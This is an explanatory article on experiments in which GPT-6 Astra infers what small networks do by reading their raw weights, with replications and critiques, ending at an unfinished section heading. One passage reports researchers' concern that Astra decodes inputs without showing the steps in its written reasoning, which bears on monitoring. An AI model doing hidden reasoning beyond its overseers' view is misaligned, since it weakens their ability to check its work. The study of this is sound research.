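# How GPT-6 Astra reads raw neural network weights and infers what the parts do

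## What was tested and what it means to read a network's weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) reported that a language model could tell what another neural network does by reading its weights. Weights are the stored numbers that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs. The model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. People normally find out what a network does by running it. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead printed the weights of seven small networks as rows of numbers and asked Astra, in plain English, which game each one plays or which shape it draws. Astra got all seven right. They also had Astra repair faulty networks and write new ones from scratch, and they called all of this weight-space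 programming. Headlines focused on Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, which raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights.

The work came out as a post on Takehi's personal website, with logs in a public GitHub repository. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, a VentureBeat report from the same day, calls it a research blog post. Other early readers, including the programmer Simon Willison in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026), call it a paper. "Blog post" is the better description. Kundu (2026), who repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, notes that most tests in the MIT post were attempted only one to four times and that the post gives no rules for grading the answers. Takehi and colleagues present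 the results as early.

### A network small enough to read by hand

Take a network that moves a paddle under a falling ball. It has two inputs, the ball's column *b* and the paddle's column *p*. Each input connects to two hidden units, which hold intermediate values, and each hidden unit connects to two outputs, one for "right" and one for "left". Every connection has a weight. To compute a hidden unit, the network multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose the ball's two weights are 1 and −1 and the paddle's are −1 and 1. Then

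- hidden unit 1 = max(0, *b* − *p*)
- hidden unit 2 = max(0, *p* − *b*)

Hidden unit 1 connects to the "right" output with a weight of 1 and to the "left" output with a weight of 0, and hidden unit 2 does the reverse. When the ball is in column 7 and the paddle is in column 4, hidden unit 1 is 3 and hidden unit 2 is 0. The "right" output is therefore 3 and the "left" output is 0, so the paddle moves right.

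One such run, from input to output, is called a forward pass. The 3 and the 0 in the hidden units are activations, the intermediate values computed along the way. They change with every input, while the eight weights stay the same. A network like this one, which takes the state of a game and chooses an action, is called a policy network. Larger networks have several layers of hidden units. The weights between the input values and the first hidden units are called the input layer. Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each unit, and the weight counts below include biases.

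In the format that Takehi and colleagues used, with one line for each unit that sends a value forward, the whole paddle network is this:

```
W1
 1  -1
-1   1
W2
 1   0
 0   1
```

The smallest network in the MIT experiments has 17,253 weights. That is exactly the number in a network with 500 inputs (a 10×10 board with five kinds of information about each cell), two hidden layers of 32 units and five possible actions. With that architecture, about 93% of the weights are in the input layer.

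### Why the numbers are hard to read

Atkinson (2024) observes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture (the plan of which unit connects to which) fully specify what it will do on every possible input. But inferring that behaviour from the weights is difficult. Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025) write in *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields* that researchers have traditionally treated weights as opaque by-products of training. Most who did try to read them, including Atkinson, trained a second network to predict some property of the first from its weights. Takehi and colleagues instead asked Astra to interpret the weights without training it for the task.

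One difficulty is that the numbers carry no labels. If *b* stands for a room's temperature and *p* for the thermostat setting, and the outputs are renamed "cool" and "heat", the same eight weights run an air conditioner. Nobody can tell from the weights alone which machine this is. A reader who names the task therefore needs outside information, such as a description of the inputs. Astra had such a description in the game tests, as Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. The prompt labelled the types of input ("agent", "moving objects" and so on) but not the hidden units.

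The order of the hidden units is arbitrary as well. Swap the two units in the paddle network, carrying their connections along, and all eight entries in the printout change:

```
W1
-1   1
 1  -1
W2
 0   1
 1   0
```

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change how the paddle moves. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, and the network plays identically in all of them. A hidden unit's position in the list therefore doesn't show its role, so a reader has to work that out from the unit's connections. Kundu used this as a check by reordering the hidden units of the networks that Claude read and asking Claude again.

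A trained network seldom divides work among its units as neatly as in the paddle example. Suppose that one hidden unit computed *b* + *p* and another *b* − *p*. With the ball at 7 and the paddle at 4, they would hold 11 and 3. Neither number is a position, but half their sum is the ball's column and half their difference is the paddle's, so each unit helps to represent both positions. Nothing in training discourages such arrangements. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, describes the exact functions of a trained network's components as "almost impossible to disentangle". It contrasts this with the networks that Astra writes itself, where Astra plans what each unit will do before setting any weights.

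### Transformers and attention heads

The language models in the experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector. In Qwen3.5-0.8B the vector is 1,024 numbers long (Barry, 2026, *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*). A direction is a pattern across those numbers that may carry one piece of information, for instance that the model has started to repeat itself.

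Two kinds of component add to the vector. One is a block of hidden units much like those in the paddle network, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The other is the attention head, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Kundu summarises the standard analysis of a head, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2021. One product of weight matrices, the query–key circuit, determines which earlier positions the head draws on. Another, the output–value circuit, determines what the head adds to the vector from those positions. In a copying head, the two circuits together find earlier text and make the model more likely to repeat it. If a page contains the name "Kowalski" and later the letters "Kowal", a copying head raises the chance that "ski" comes next.

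Anyone with the weights can calculate both products and use them to look for copying heads without running the model. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains a network's behaviour by the computations of its parts. Its researchers use weights, but they usually also run the network, recording activations and interfering with units to see what happens.

### The eight experiments

The MIT post describes eight experiments, which differ in what Astra was allowed to use. In unaided reading, Astra got the weights as text and had to answer in a single reply. The prompt for the game tests, which Willison reproduces, explicitly ruled out tools: "no code execution, no calculator, nothing to run". In code-assisted reading, Astra could analyse the weights in Python but could not run the network. In the remaining experiments, it could also run the network, within a budget.

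Size alone is a reason to analyze the larger networks with code instead of reading their printed weights. Kundu found that printing a policy network of 13,586 weights to three decimal places took 62,900 tokens for Claude. At the same rate, the small transformers of experiment 3 would take more than 30 million.

The sizes and access rules below come from Kundu's summary and a table by Honnibal (2026) in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and a sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear.

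| No. | Task | Weights in the network | Weights printed as text | Python | Forward passes | Tests reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the game that a policy network plays | 17,253 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Name the shape that a diffusion model draws | 23,824 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Name a transformer's training language and its copying heads | 7.2 million | No | Yes | No | Yes |
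| 4 | Repair a policy that drives a car into a ramp and stalls | 171,664 | Yes | No | No, but Astra had a record of one failed episode | Indirectly, through the repair |
| 5 | Write game-playing networks from scratch | About 20,000 | All zeros at the start | No | No | No |
| 6 | Write a network that plays Go on a 9×9 board | 1.5 million | No | Yes | 0 to 50 batches | No |
| 7 | Pick the sycophantic one of two Gemma 3 models | 270 million | No | Yes | None at first; later, attention patterns on up to 16 texts | Yes |
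| 8 | Make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics | 800 million | No | Yes | 10, 25 or 50 batches | Indirectly, through the repair |

The table gives budgets in "batches" because the post counts each request as one forward pass, however many inputs it contains. In the Go experiment, each request covered 128 games, so 50 requests covered 6,400 games. In the Qwen experiment, Franzen reports, a request could cover hundreds of practice problems. These budgets are small compared with ordinary training, but they still let Astra see a lot of behaviour.

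Honnibal, a computational linguist who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, objected the day after the post appeared that it doesn't separate reading weights directly from analysing them with code. Every experiment on a language model used code. The strongest Qwen attempt, by Franzen's account, took 158 conversational turns, 80 runs of Python and 20.3 hours (4.7 of them lost to a service outage). But the summary by Takehi and colleagues never mentions Python. It first says that Astra can tell what a network does just by looking at the raw weights, then introduces the Qwen repair with the word "Likewise", so a reader would naturally suppose that Astra had looked at Qwen's numbers and seen the fault. Honnibal finds unaided work only in experiments 1, 2 and 4, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights.

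He objects to more than the wording. He argues that a single technique that could both write a small network from scratch and improve a large existing one would suggest a deep capability, some overall grasp of what weights do. He considers two separate techniques with one success each much weaker evidence. He also sees the Qwen work as something human engineers already do, since they routinely write snippets of code to analyse and modify weights. He grants that doing this productively is "not nothing", and that models from a year or two earlier would have failed at every one of these tasks.

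The objection is sound as applied to the post's summary, and Willison and Goworek and colleagues both take it up. For the narrower question of reading weights, though, whether Astra had evidence of the network's behaviour perhaps matters more than whether it used code. In experiment 3, Astra used Python to multiply matrices, but it had to know which ones to multiply, and everything it learned about the transformers still came from their weights. Running a network is different because it reveals behaviour that the reader would otherwise have to work out from the numbers. By that test, even Honnibal's count is a little high, because Astra had a recording of the car failing in experiment 4. Only the game and shape tests rest on printed weights and the accompanying description.

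### What the MIT authors released

Outsiders can check most of this because the logs are unusually complete. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), an essay that sorts the experiments by strength of evidence, lists the logs' contents: every prompt, every reply with a summary of Astra's reasoning, every piece of code with its output, the networks that Astra read or wrote, and the evaluation behind each number. The exact changes that make up the edited Qwen model are public, and an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has rebuilt the model from the logs and rerun its evaluation. Willison tried the game prompts on his own laptop within a day, since each prompt file is self-contained and the four differ only in the weights.

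Maier also reports an audit of all 1,125 model turns, which confirmed that Astra had no tools beyond those that each experiment allowed. The audit matters for code-assisted reading because a forward pass is just a series of multiplications, and a model with the weights in a Python session could write one in a few lines. The rule "Do not run the network" therefore limits what code Astra may write, and somebody has to read that code to check whether Astra followed the rule.

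Goworek and colleagues point out that Takehi and colleagues did not release the conventionally trained networks they compared with Astra's own game players, which matters for the claims about writing weights. For reading weights, the larger gap is that OpenAI hides Astra's full reasoning and the logs contain only summaries of it. Where Astra used Python, the code shows what it calculated. The unaided tests involved no code, so their logs contain only the question, the answer and Astra's own account of how it got there.

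### Four standards for a reading

How well Astra reads weights depends on what counts as a reading. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457, yet named games correctly from 17,253 weights. The tests probably required different amounts of detail, since a rough picture of the input layer might be enough to recognise a game but useless for predicting the next move. The paddle network can illustrate four separate standards for a reading.

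The easiest standard to meet is that the reading names the right task. "It keeps a paddle under a ball" would pass, but a lucky guess would too, and a reader can often do better than chance without looking at the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a network with 32×32 inputs and ten outputs already looks like one for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Experiments 1, 2 and 7 and the part of experiment 3 about the training language require only a name or a choice.

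A reading can also match components that somebody has measured separately. For example, if the claim is that hidden unit 1 becomes active when the ball is to the right of the paddle, a few forward passes would confirm or refute it. The researchers used this kind of check in the rest of experiment 3, comparing the heads that Astra listed as copying heads with those identified by measurement. A list of heads is much harder to guess than one language out of three. But a match on copying heads is evidence only about those heads, and the rest of the transformer may remain unexplained.

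Predicting outputs is a harder test. With the ball in column 2 and the paddle in column 9, the network should choose "left", and each further position is another chance for the reading to be wrong. Goworek and colleagues applied this standard when they had language models translate a network into a Python program and compared the moves the two chose in 49,189 game states. None of the eight MIT experiments tests a reading this way. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about how the network works inside, because two programs can give the same answers by different steps.

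The last standard is that a change based on the reading has the expected effect. If hidden unit 1 drives the paddle right, then setting its weight into "right" to zero should stop the paddle from ever choosing to go right, while it still goes left as before. Experiments 4 and 8 come closest to this. The test is stronger when the expected effect is more specific. "The score will go up" is a weak prediction because more than one diagnosis can satisfy it. Astra improved Qwen by removing a direction inside two of its layers, while Claude, in Kundu's replication, got a gain of about the same size by adjusting the output end of the model and leaving that direction alone.

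## Naming games and shapes from printed weights

Takehi and colleagues trained four policy networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. In Breakout, a paddle slides along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. In Pong, the paddle moves up and down one side. In Freeway, a 1981 Atari game, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Astra received one network at a time, as 17,253 printed numbers. By the MIT team's count, it named all four games correctly, though its answer for Freeway is correct only if judged leniently. It reported 99% confidence in its Breakout answer.

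### The game prompt

All four games use the same 10×10 board, with a border that leaves 8×8 cells to play in. For each cell the network receives five numbers, one per channel, and the prompt labels the channels agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and previous frame. When the paddle is on a cell, the agent channel has a 1 there. The previous frame lets the network compute the ball's direction, which a single position can't show. The five outputs are moving in each of the four directions and doing nothing.

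According to the prompt text that Willison reproduces, the network "was trained with reinforcement learning to play a game on this grid", and Astra has to say which game. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Kundu notes that the prompt offers no list of games to choose from. The replies that Willison got from another model give the name of a game, a short description of how it works and a confidence level. Since only the weights differ between the four prompts, Astra must have used them to reach its four different answers, unless it was lucky.

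The channel labels supply information that the weights lack. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* calls this information a "semantic anchor". Without the labels, a row of large weights along the bottom of the board could represent a paddle, a floor or a line of spikes.

### Finding a paddle in the printout

The network has 500 inputs, because the board has 100 cells with five channels each. Its weights add up as follows:

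| Part of the network | Connections | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 500 × 32 = 16,000 | 32 |
| First to second hidden layer | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 32 |
| Second hidden layer to actions | 32 × 5 = 160 | 5 |
| Total | 17,184 | 69 |

The two totals make 17,253. All but 1,253 of the numbers are connections from the board to the first hidden layer, and they come in a fixed order. Counting rows, columns and channels from zero,

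- cell = 10 × row + column
- input = 5 × cell + channel

Goedecke relies on this order when he rearranges the 500 lines of the input layer into a board. The agent channel is number 0, so the agent channel for column 4 of row 8, the lowest row in play, is input 5 × 84 = 420. Its line in the printout has 32 weights, one for each unit in the first hidden layer.

The next cell to the right is input 425. A paddle that travels the whole bottom row uses inputs 405, 410, 415, up to 440, so it appears in the text as eight lines with unusually large numbers, five lines apart. A paddle that moves up and down column 8 uses inputs 90, 140, 190, up to 440, and its lines are 50 apart. Two cells that touch on the board can therefore be 1,600 numbers apart in the printout, which is one reason a person scrolling through it would not notice the pattern.

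To say how large a line is, treat its 32 weights as a vector and calculate the length:

length = √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₃₂²)

When the paddle is on the cell, its input is 1, and the network adds these 32 weights to the totals of the 32 hidden units. The length measures how far the paddle's presence there moves the first hidden layer. Goworek and colleagues report that half the weights in a conventionally trained game network are smaller than about 0.08, while the largest is a little under 9. A line of 32 weights of size 0.08 has a length of 0.45. If eight of them grow to 1, the length rises to 2.9.

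Training produces this contrast almost automatically. The gradient, which determines how each training step changes a weight, is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is zero in every game the network plays, the gradient is also zero and the weight keeps its small random starting value. In Breakout the paddle never leaves the bottom row, so 92 of the 100 agent lines should stay close to their starting values. Goworek and colleagues conclude that the input layer is close to a record of where each kind of object appeared. This differs a little from a record of what the network has learned to do. A network that played Breakout badly would probably show much the same pattern, because its paddle would have moved along the same row.

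The agent channel looks different in each of the four games. According to Goworek and colleagues, Breakout's large agent weights fill one row, Pong's fill one column, and Pac-Man's trace the passages of its maze. Freeway's run up the centre of the board, and a row of reward along the top marks the far side of the road. A reader can tell the four games apart using 3,200 of the 17,253 numbers if they can put those numbers back in their places.

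Astra explained its answer in the same way. In Maier's summary, the agent's weights lie along the bottom row, so the agent must be a paddle and the game must be Breakout. For Pac-Man, Astra also drew a diagram of the maze, which inspired *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) to test how well it can picture other things from numbers alone. The diagram is better evidence than the game's name that Astra read the weights. Anyone who knows Breakout could say that the paddle is at the bottom, but knowing Pac-Man doesn't tell anyone where the walls are in a small maze that MIT researchers made for their own version.

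### The heatmap objection

Goedecke argues that this is not very surprising. Every input belongs to one cell and one labelled kind of object, so it is easy to calculate which parts of the board the network responds to. His three lines of Python load the file, pick out the input layer, then sort its 500 lines by channel, row and column and calculate the length of each as a vector. This produces five small heatmaps per game, in which brighter cells have longer weight vectors. He thinks a person who saw these without titles could immediately name at least three of the four games, just from where the player is and where things move. Goworek and colleagues drew the same maps and agree that the paddle and the maze are easy to spot.

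A reader on Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site, found the heatmaps less obvious. Goedecke answered that this probably reflected unfamiliarity with what toy game maps look like and with the games researchers tend to build. He may well be right, but if a person needs to know which games researchers usually pick, the heatmap alone isn't enough to identify the game. A band along the bottom with things moving above it and rewards at the top fits both Breakout and Space Invaders. Someone who expects a researcher's toy project to be Breakout could guess correctly even though the heatmap fits both games. Goedecke doesn't report the easy experiment of showing the maps to people who hadn't seen the answers.

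The maps may not be obvious to everyone, but he is right about where the information is. A heatmap of the input layer leaves out the 1,253 numbers that turn the hidden units into moves, and it ignores the signs of the weights it does use. In the two-input paddle network described earlier, the ball's weights are 1 and −1 and the paddle's are −1 and 1, so each input's weight vector has a length of √2. Reversing all four signs leaves both lengths unchanged, but hidden unit 1 then computes max(0, *p* − *b*), which is positive when the paddle is to the right of the ball. That unit still drives the paddle right, so the paddle moves away from the ball. This network has the same heatmap as the one that catches the ball, so a reader could name the game correctly for both without being able to tell them apart.

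So naming the game requires much less than understanding how the network plays. Astra may have looked further, but its answer isn't evidence that it did.

The objection does less to explain how Astra managed without Python. Producing an exact heatmap means squaring 16,000 numbers, then computing 500 sums and 500 square roots, all from a printout that would take about 80,000 tokens at the rate Kundu measured for Claude. Goedecke assumes that Astra did calculate the lengths in its head, which he calls superhuman mental arithmetic but not superhuman AI research. But Astra may not have needed exact lengths. Noticing that every fifth line between 405 and 440 contains big numbers would be enough to identify Breakout. Astra would still have to keep its place across hundreds of nearly identical lines, which it evidently can do, though a person would find it tedious.

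### Circles, squares and triangles

The shape test used diffusion networks. During training, a program adds random noise to a clean image, and the network learns what to remove. Applied repeatedly, the trained network can turn pure noise into a new picture. Takehi and colleagues trained three of these networks, one each for drawing circles, squares and triangles, with 23,824 weights per network. Astra again had no tools, and it named the correct shape for all three.

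The weight total exactly matches that of a network for 12×12 images that takes in 144 noisy pixels and 16 numbers describing the amount of noise, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units, and outputs 144 pixels. Other designs could have the same total, but this one resembles Kundu's own shape networks, which take in 272 numbers and output 256 pixels, again leaving 16 inputs for the noise.

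In the last layer of a 12×12 network, each line of the printout has one weight for every pixel. Cut such a line into twelve rows of twelve and it becomes a small picture, showing which pixels the hidden unit makes brighter and which it makes darker. The network's output is a sum of these pictures:

output = *B* + *h*₁*P*₁ + *h*₂*P*₂ + … + *h*₆₄*P*₆₄

Here *P*₁ is the picture belonging to hidden unit 1, *h*₁ is that unit's activation and *B* is a picture made of the biases. A network that draws only triangles has to build them from these 64 pictures, so the pictures are likely to contain slanted edges and corners. Maier writes that the output weights are already close to pictures of the shape. Each weight in the first layer of the game networks, and in the last layer of the shape networks, corresponds to a known place in an image. Astra could get the answer from those weights without following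 what happens in the middle of the network.

Astra also drew the three shapes it named, all as outlines, but the networks generate filled shapes. The word "square" fits both a filled square and an outline, but an outline is a badly wrong prediction of the network's output. A filled square eight pixels wide has 64 bright pixels and its outline has 28, so the drawing would miss the other 36.

This could have happened in at least two ways. If the training images varied in size or position, pixels near the edges would change from picture to picture while those near the centre stayed bright. The network could then leave much of the centre to the biases, and the hidden units' weights would be strongest around the edges. Astra would have read those weights correctly but forgotten to add *B*. Or Astra may have inferred the word "triangle" from a few slanted edges and then drawn one as people usually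 do, with three lines. The drawings alone aren't enough to tell which happened. By the standards set out earlier, Astra's reply passed on naming the task but failed on predicting the output.

Maier finds the outlines telling, and they are probably the most informative result in the shape test. A consistent mistake at least shows how far GPT-6 Astra got in reading the weights, whereas three correct names could be partly or entirely guesses.

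### What seven correct answers can show

When a question is open-ended, it is hard to say how often a guess would be right. If the prompt had listed four games, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without a list, the chance rate can't be found by counting the many possible games, because guessers don't treat them all as equally likely. A description of a small grid with an agent, rewards and obstacles already suggests Pac-Man or Snake far more strongly than chess.

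The identical wording of the four prompts gives a way around this. Suppose that a reader ignores the weights completely. This reader has the same chance of answering "Pac-Man" to all of them, the same chance of answering "Pong" to all of them, and so on. Call the chances of the four correct answers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. They can't add up to more than 1. The chance of giving the right answer to every prompt is *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*, and that product is largest when each of them is a quarter:

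¼ × ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/256

So a reader who ignored the weights would name all four games correctly at most 0.4% of the time, even if it knew the four games in advance. It would do worse if it favoured any one answer. If the shape prompts also differ only in their weights, the same argument gives a limit of 1/27, or 3.7%, whether or not those prompts mention the three shapes. The game result is therefore decent evidence that Astra used the weights, and the shape result is weaker evidence.

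Both results come from too few trials to give a good estimate of how often Astra would succeed. A reader that is right half the time would name all four games correctly one time in 16, and all three shapes one time in eight. Several groups have since done repeated runs, which can narrow the estimate. The results also don't show how Astra would do on other games. Takehi and colleagues chose four well-known games that each put the player in a very different part of the board. Two games with the same layout but different rules would have been a harder test.

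The count of four also depends on the marking, and no grading rules are stated. According to Goworek and colleagues, Astra called the Freeway network "Frogger", a 1981 arcade game in which the player guides a frog across a road and then a river. Accepting that answer is reasonable if the aim is to see whether Astra recognised someone crossing lanes of traffic, and the chance calculation still holds as long as no answer counts as correct for two of the games. If only the exact title counts, the score is three out of four.

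The weights did contain evidence against Frogger. The frog can hop sideways, so a network trained on that game should have large agent weights across much of the board. In the Freeway network, they form a vertical band because the chicken only moves up and down. A reader who examined the agent channel carefully could have ruled out Frogger, or at least noted that this version lacked sideways movement. Astra seems instead to have matched a rough layout to the most famous game that fits.

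That kind of error makes the description in each answer more useful than the title. A network that was never given the word "Freeway" can't contain it, so naming the game also takes cultural knowledge from outside the weights. "The agent moves only up and down" is a claim about the network that anyone can check against the weights or by running a few games. A stricter test would have chosen a few such claims to check for each network in advance.

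### What Astra's explanations are worth

Astra may have looked at the agent channel, decided it showed a paddle and then inferred Breakout, or it may have thought of Breakout early on and then found a paddle. Its published explanation gives the first order, but that is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

The logs contain only a summary of Astra's reasoning, and a summary of a long search is likely to leave out wrong turns and put conclusions closer to their reasons than they originally were. Kundu warns of the same limitation with Claude, since everything he quotes of its reasoning comes from summaries or final answers. When Maier sorted his evidence for the MIT post by strength, he put Astra's explanations in the weaker half, along with the small tests.

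Willison also ran the game prompts on Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model that shows its full reasoning rather than a summary. It took 43,506 tokens and about 46 minutes on his laptop to reach Pac-Man, and he found its reasoning almost incomprehensible, but small parts of it can be checked. In the sample he prints, Qwen is looking for large agent weights around row 8, columns 7 and 8, and it lists "line436 input435". Dividing 435 by 5 gives 87 with no remainder. Cell 87 is row 8, column 7, and a remainder of 0 means the agent channel, so Qwen had the position right. It was going through the lines one by one and converting their numbers into positions on the board. Astra may do the same, but nobody outside OpenAI can see its full reasoning.

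Even complete written reasoning might not include the important step, because language models can do some computation while reading, before they write anything. Eam and Skye took a picture of the jack of spades, 100 pixels wide and 150 high, and turned it into a plain list of about 45,000 colour values, with nothing to show where each row of pixels ended. They told Astra to use no tools except to read the file. It suggested a playing card, probably the jack of spades. They tried again with a card 94 pixels wide, in case Astra had assumed the width was a round number, and got the same answer.

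Astra's explanation mentioned a white background, a rounded grey border, black marks in the corners and a colourful design repeated upside down. These are good reasons to think of a court card, but they are visible only after the numbers have been arranged into a picture. The explanation doesn't say how Astra found the picture's width, which it would need to locate the border and corners. Eam and Skye take this as a sign that Astra can do much of its decoding without showing it in its written reasoning, and they worry about what that means for monitoring such models.

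Astra's explanation of Breakout has the same gap. "The agent's weights lie along the bottom row" is what a person would say after looking at Goedecke's heatmap. It doesn't show whether Astra converted line numbers one at a time, as Qwen did, or took in the layout more or less at once, as it seems to have done with the card. A model that had guessed Breakout first might well write the same thing. Changing the weights and seeing whether the answer changes is a better test of what Astra relies on, because it doesn't depend on Astra's account.

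## Repeated trials, shuffled weights and unfamiliar games

The day after the MIT post appeared, Goworek and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute began a three-day sprint to repeat its experiments. They showed each of the four game networks three times to Astra and three times to Claude Opus 5.5. Each model named the right game in all 12 of its runs. On the three shape networks, Astra was right in all 9 runs and Opus 5.5 in 8.

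Luck can't explain the game results, because a reader who ignored the weights would have at most a 1 in 256 chance of naming all four games correctly in a round, and at most about a 1 in 17 million chance of doing so three times in a row. Astra's true success rate is less certain, since a model that was right 78% of the time would still score 12 out of 12 about one time in 20. The 12 runs also cover only four networks, and three correct answers about one Breakout network are weak evidence of how Astra would do on another.

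### What shuffling rules out

Goworek and colleagues then scrambled the numbers within each weight matrix and asked again. Both models did no better than chance. Scrambling didn't change the layers, the number of lines in the printout or the set of values in each matrix, so Astra must have used the positions of the numbers in the original. If it had recognised Breakout from the description of the board or the spread of the weights, scrambling would have made no difference.

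It is harder to tell which positions the model used, because shuffling destroys every pattern at once. Suppose each of the paddle's eight lines in the Breakout network contains eight weights of size 1. Shuffling scatters those 64 weights at random over all 500 lines of the input layer, so about 60 lines end up with one or two of them. This erases the heatmap that Goedecke drew, and shuffling also erases every pattern deeper in the network. A reader who looked only at the heatmap would therefore fall to chance, and so would a reader who could work out every move.

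A more limited shuffle could distinguish these two readers. It would rearrange the 32 weights within each line of the input layer but leave the lines where they are. Every line would keep its length, so the heatmap wouldn't change, but the weights would lead to the wrong hidden units and the network would make nonsensical moves. If Astra still answered "Breakout" with 99% confidence, it would be going by the layout alone. Goworek and colleagues don't report trying this.

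Kundu's check on Claude, which reordered the hidden units, has the opposite weakness because it changes too little. On his Atari networks, Claude was right in 6 of 8 runs with reordered units and 14 of 20 without. But reordering changes only the order of the values in each line, and Kundu concluded that the check was close to trivial for a model that reads line by line.

He learned more from untrained networks. His prompts always allowed "untrained" as an answer, and Claude gave it for all ten of these networks, often because it recognised the scale of the random starting values. This shows that Claude does not name a game for every network it sees, but it could have passed this test by recognising training while only guessing at the task.

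Claude sometimes guessed in that way. Kundu trained networks on four standard control problems and padded them all to eight inputs and four outputs, so that Claude couldn't identify the task by the network's size. But those are the dimensions of LunarLander, a benchmark in which a program lands a spacecraft, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs. It was right every time about the real LunarLander network, so Kundu would have recorded a perfect score if he had tested only that one.

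### Inputs without a board

Kundu's Atari networks have no board for Claude to reconstruct. Their only input was the console's memory, 128 numbers in which one might hold the ball's horizontal position and the next something unrelated, so the large weights don't form a picture. Claude named Pong and Freeway in all five runs of each and Breakout in four of five, but it never named Ms. Pac-Man.

For Pong and Breakout, the model correctly picked out the memory locations with the largest weights and matched them to maps of Atari memory it recalled from published work. For Freeway, it used the output biases, which were positive for every action that includes moving up. For Ms. Pac-Man, it again found the important locations but recalled no map that fitted, and its most common guess was Breakout. Kundu distinguishes reading, which is finding the inputs a network depends on, from recall, which is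 naming them. The model's confidence seemed to track whether recall had succeeded, averaging 71% on correct answers and 23% on wrong ones.

Claude also did worse on Kundu's shape networks than on the MIT ones, getting 9 of 15 correct. In every run on the circle network, it described handwritten digits, and one of those descriptions counted as correct only because it included the word "ring". So the near-perfect scores on the MIT networks don't carry over to similar small networks, at least for Claude.

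### Three new games

To find out whether Astra reads more than layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games. They kept the MIT team's grid, channels, actions, network size and prompt, trained each network for a billion steps, and asked Astra about each one three times. The games were

- a reversed Space Invaders, in which the agent is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship, dodging the bullets that the ship fires upwards
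- Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine fixed holes and the agent walks to one and hits it by choosing "no-op", the action that normally does nothing
- a shooter, in which the agent stays on the middle row and "up" and "down" fire at targets above and below. A missed shot wraps around the board and can hit the agent from the other side.

The team did not score these answers numerically. They compared Astra's descriptions with the rules, which is more informative than marking the titles but leaves more room for judgement.

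Astra recovered the layout every time. It found nine holes in a three-by-three grid, some containing something dangerous, and identified the game as Whac-A-Mole in all three runs. It also inferred that the asteroid moves down and sideways through moving hazards towards a reward on the bottom row.

The best evidence came from an earlier Whac-A-Mole network that the team had trained for only ten million steps. This network had learned to use only six of the nine holes. Astra identified exactly those six, although it mistook the game for a treasure hunt. Knowing the rules of Whac-A-Mole wouldn't have helped predict which holes this network used, so Astra must have worked that out from the weights.

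Astra did much worse at inferring how the games work. In Whac-A-Mole, it thought the agent collects a mole by stepping on it. It never noticed that the spaceship fires the bullets, and it didn't mention in any run on the shooter that missed shots wrap around. It answered "Frogger" all three times for the asteroid game, as it had for Freeway in the MIT experiment. Goworek and colleagues leave open whether Astra falls back on Frogger by habit or these layouts actually resemble it.

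The whacking mistake shows why mechanics are harder. "No-op" had the lowest bias of the five actions, and Astra took this to mean that the agent avoids it. But a bias is only the starting value of an output, before the hidden units add anything. Suppose the bias for "no-op" is −3, and the hidden units add 8 when the agent is standing on a mole:

- away from a mole: −3 + 0 = −3
- on a mole: −3 + 8 = 5

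If the other actions score about 0, the agent always chooses "no-op" when it is on a mole and almost never otherwise. A low bias could mean that the agent avoids the action or that the action is useful in only one situation. To tell which, a reader has to find out what raises the output. The agent's position and the mole's position are on separate lines of the printout, and each input can reach each action by 32 × 32 = 1,024 routes through the two hidden layers.

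Some of the other mechanics may not be in the weights at all, because a policy network only chooses moves. It can learn to dodge a bullet without representing where the bullet came from, and a network that dodges shots from a spaceship could be nearly identical to one that dodges falling rocks. Goworek and colleagues argue that the missed mechanics are the kind of behaviour a safety audit would need to catch. That criticism is fair for the whacking mistake, which was about what the network itself does, but less fair for the source of the bullets, which is part of the game.

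Astra sometimes worked out more than the layout. In the asteroid game, it correctly inferred that "up" has the same effect as doing nothing. The input layer alone can't show this, because the actions are at the other end of the network. In one of the three shooter runs, Astra noticed that the agent never leaves its row even though "up" and "down" have strong, specialised weights. It inferred that those actions must do something else and described "a two-directional shooting gallery", with 64% confidence. In the other two runs, it mistook the targets for things to catch. One success in three runs is too little evidence to say how often Astra can reason like this, but it does show that Astra can use more than the heatmap.

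### How other models did

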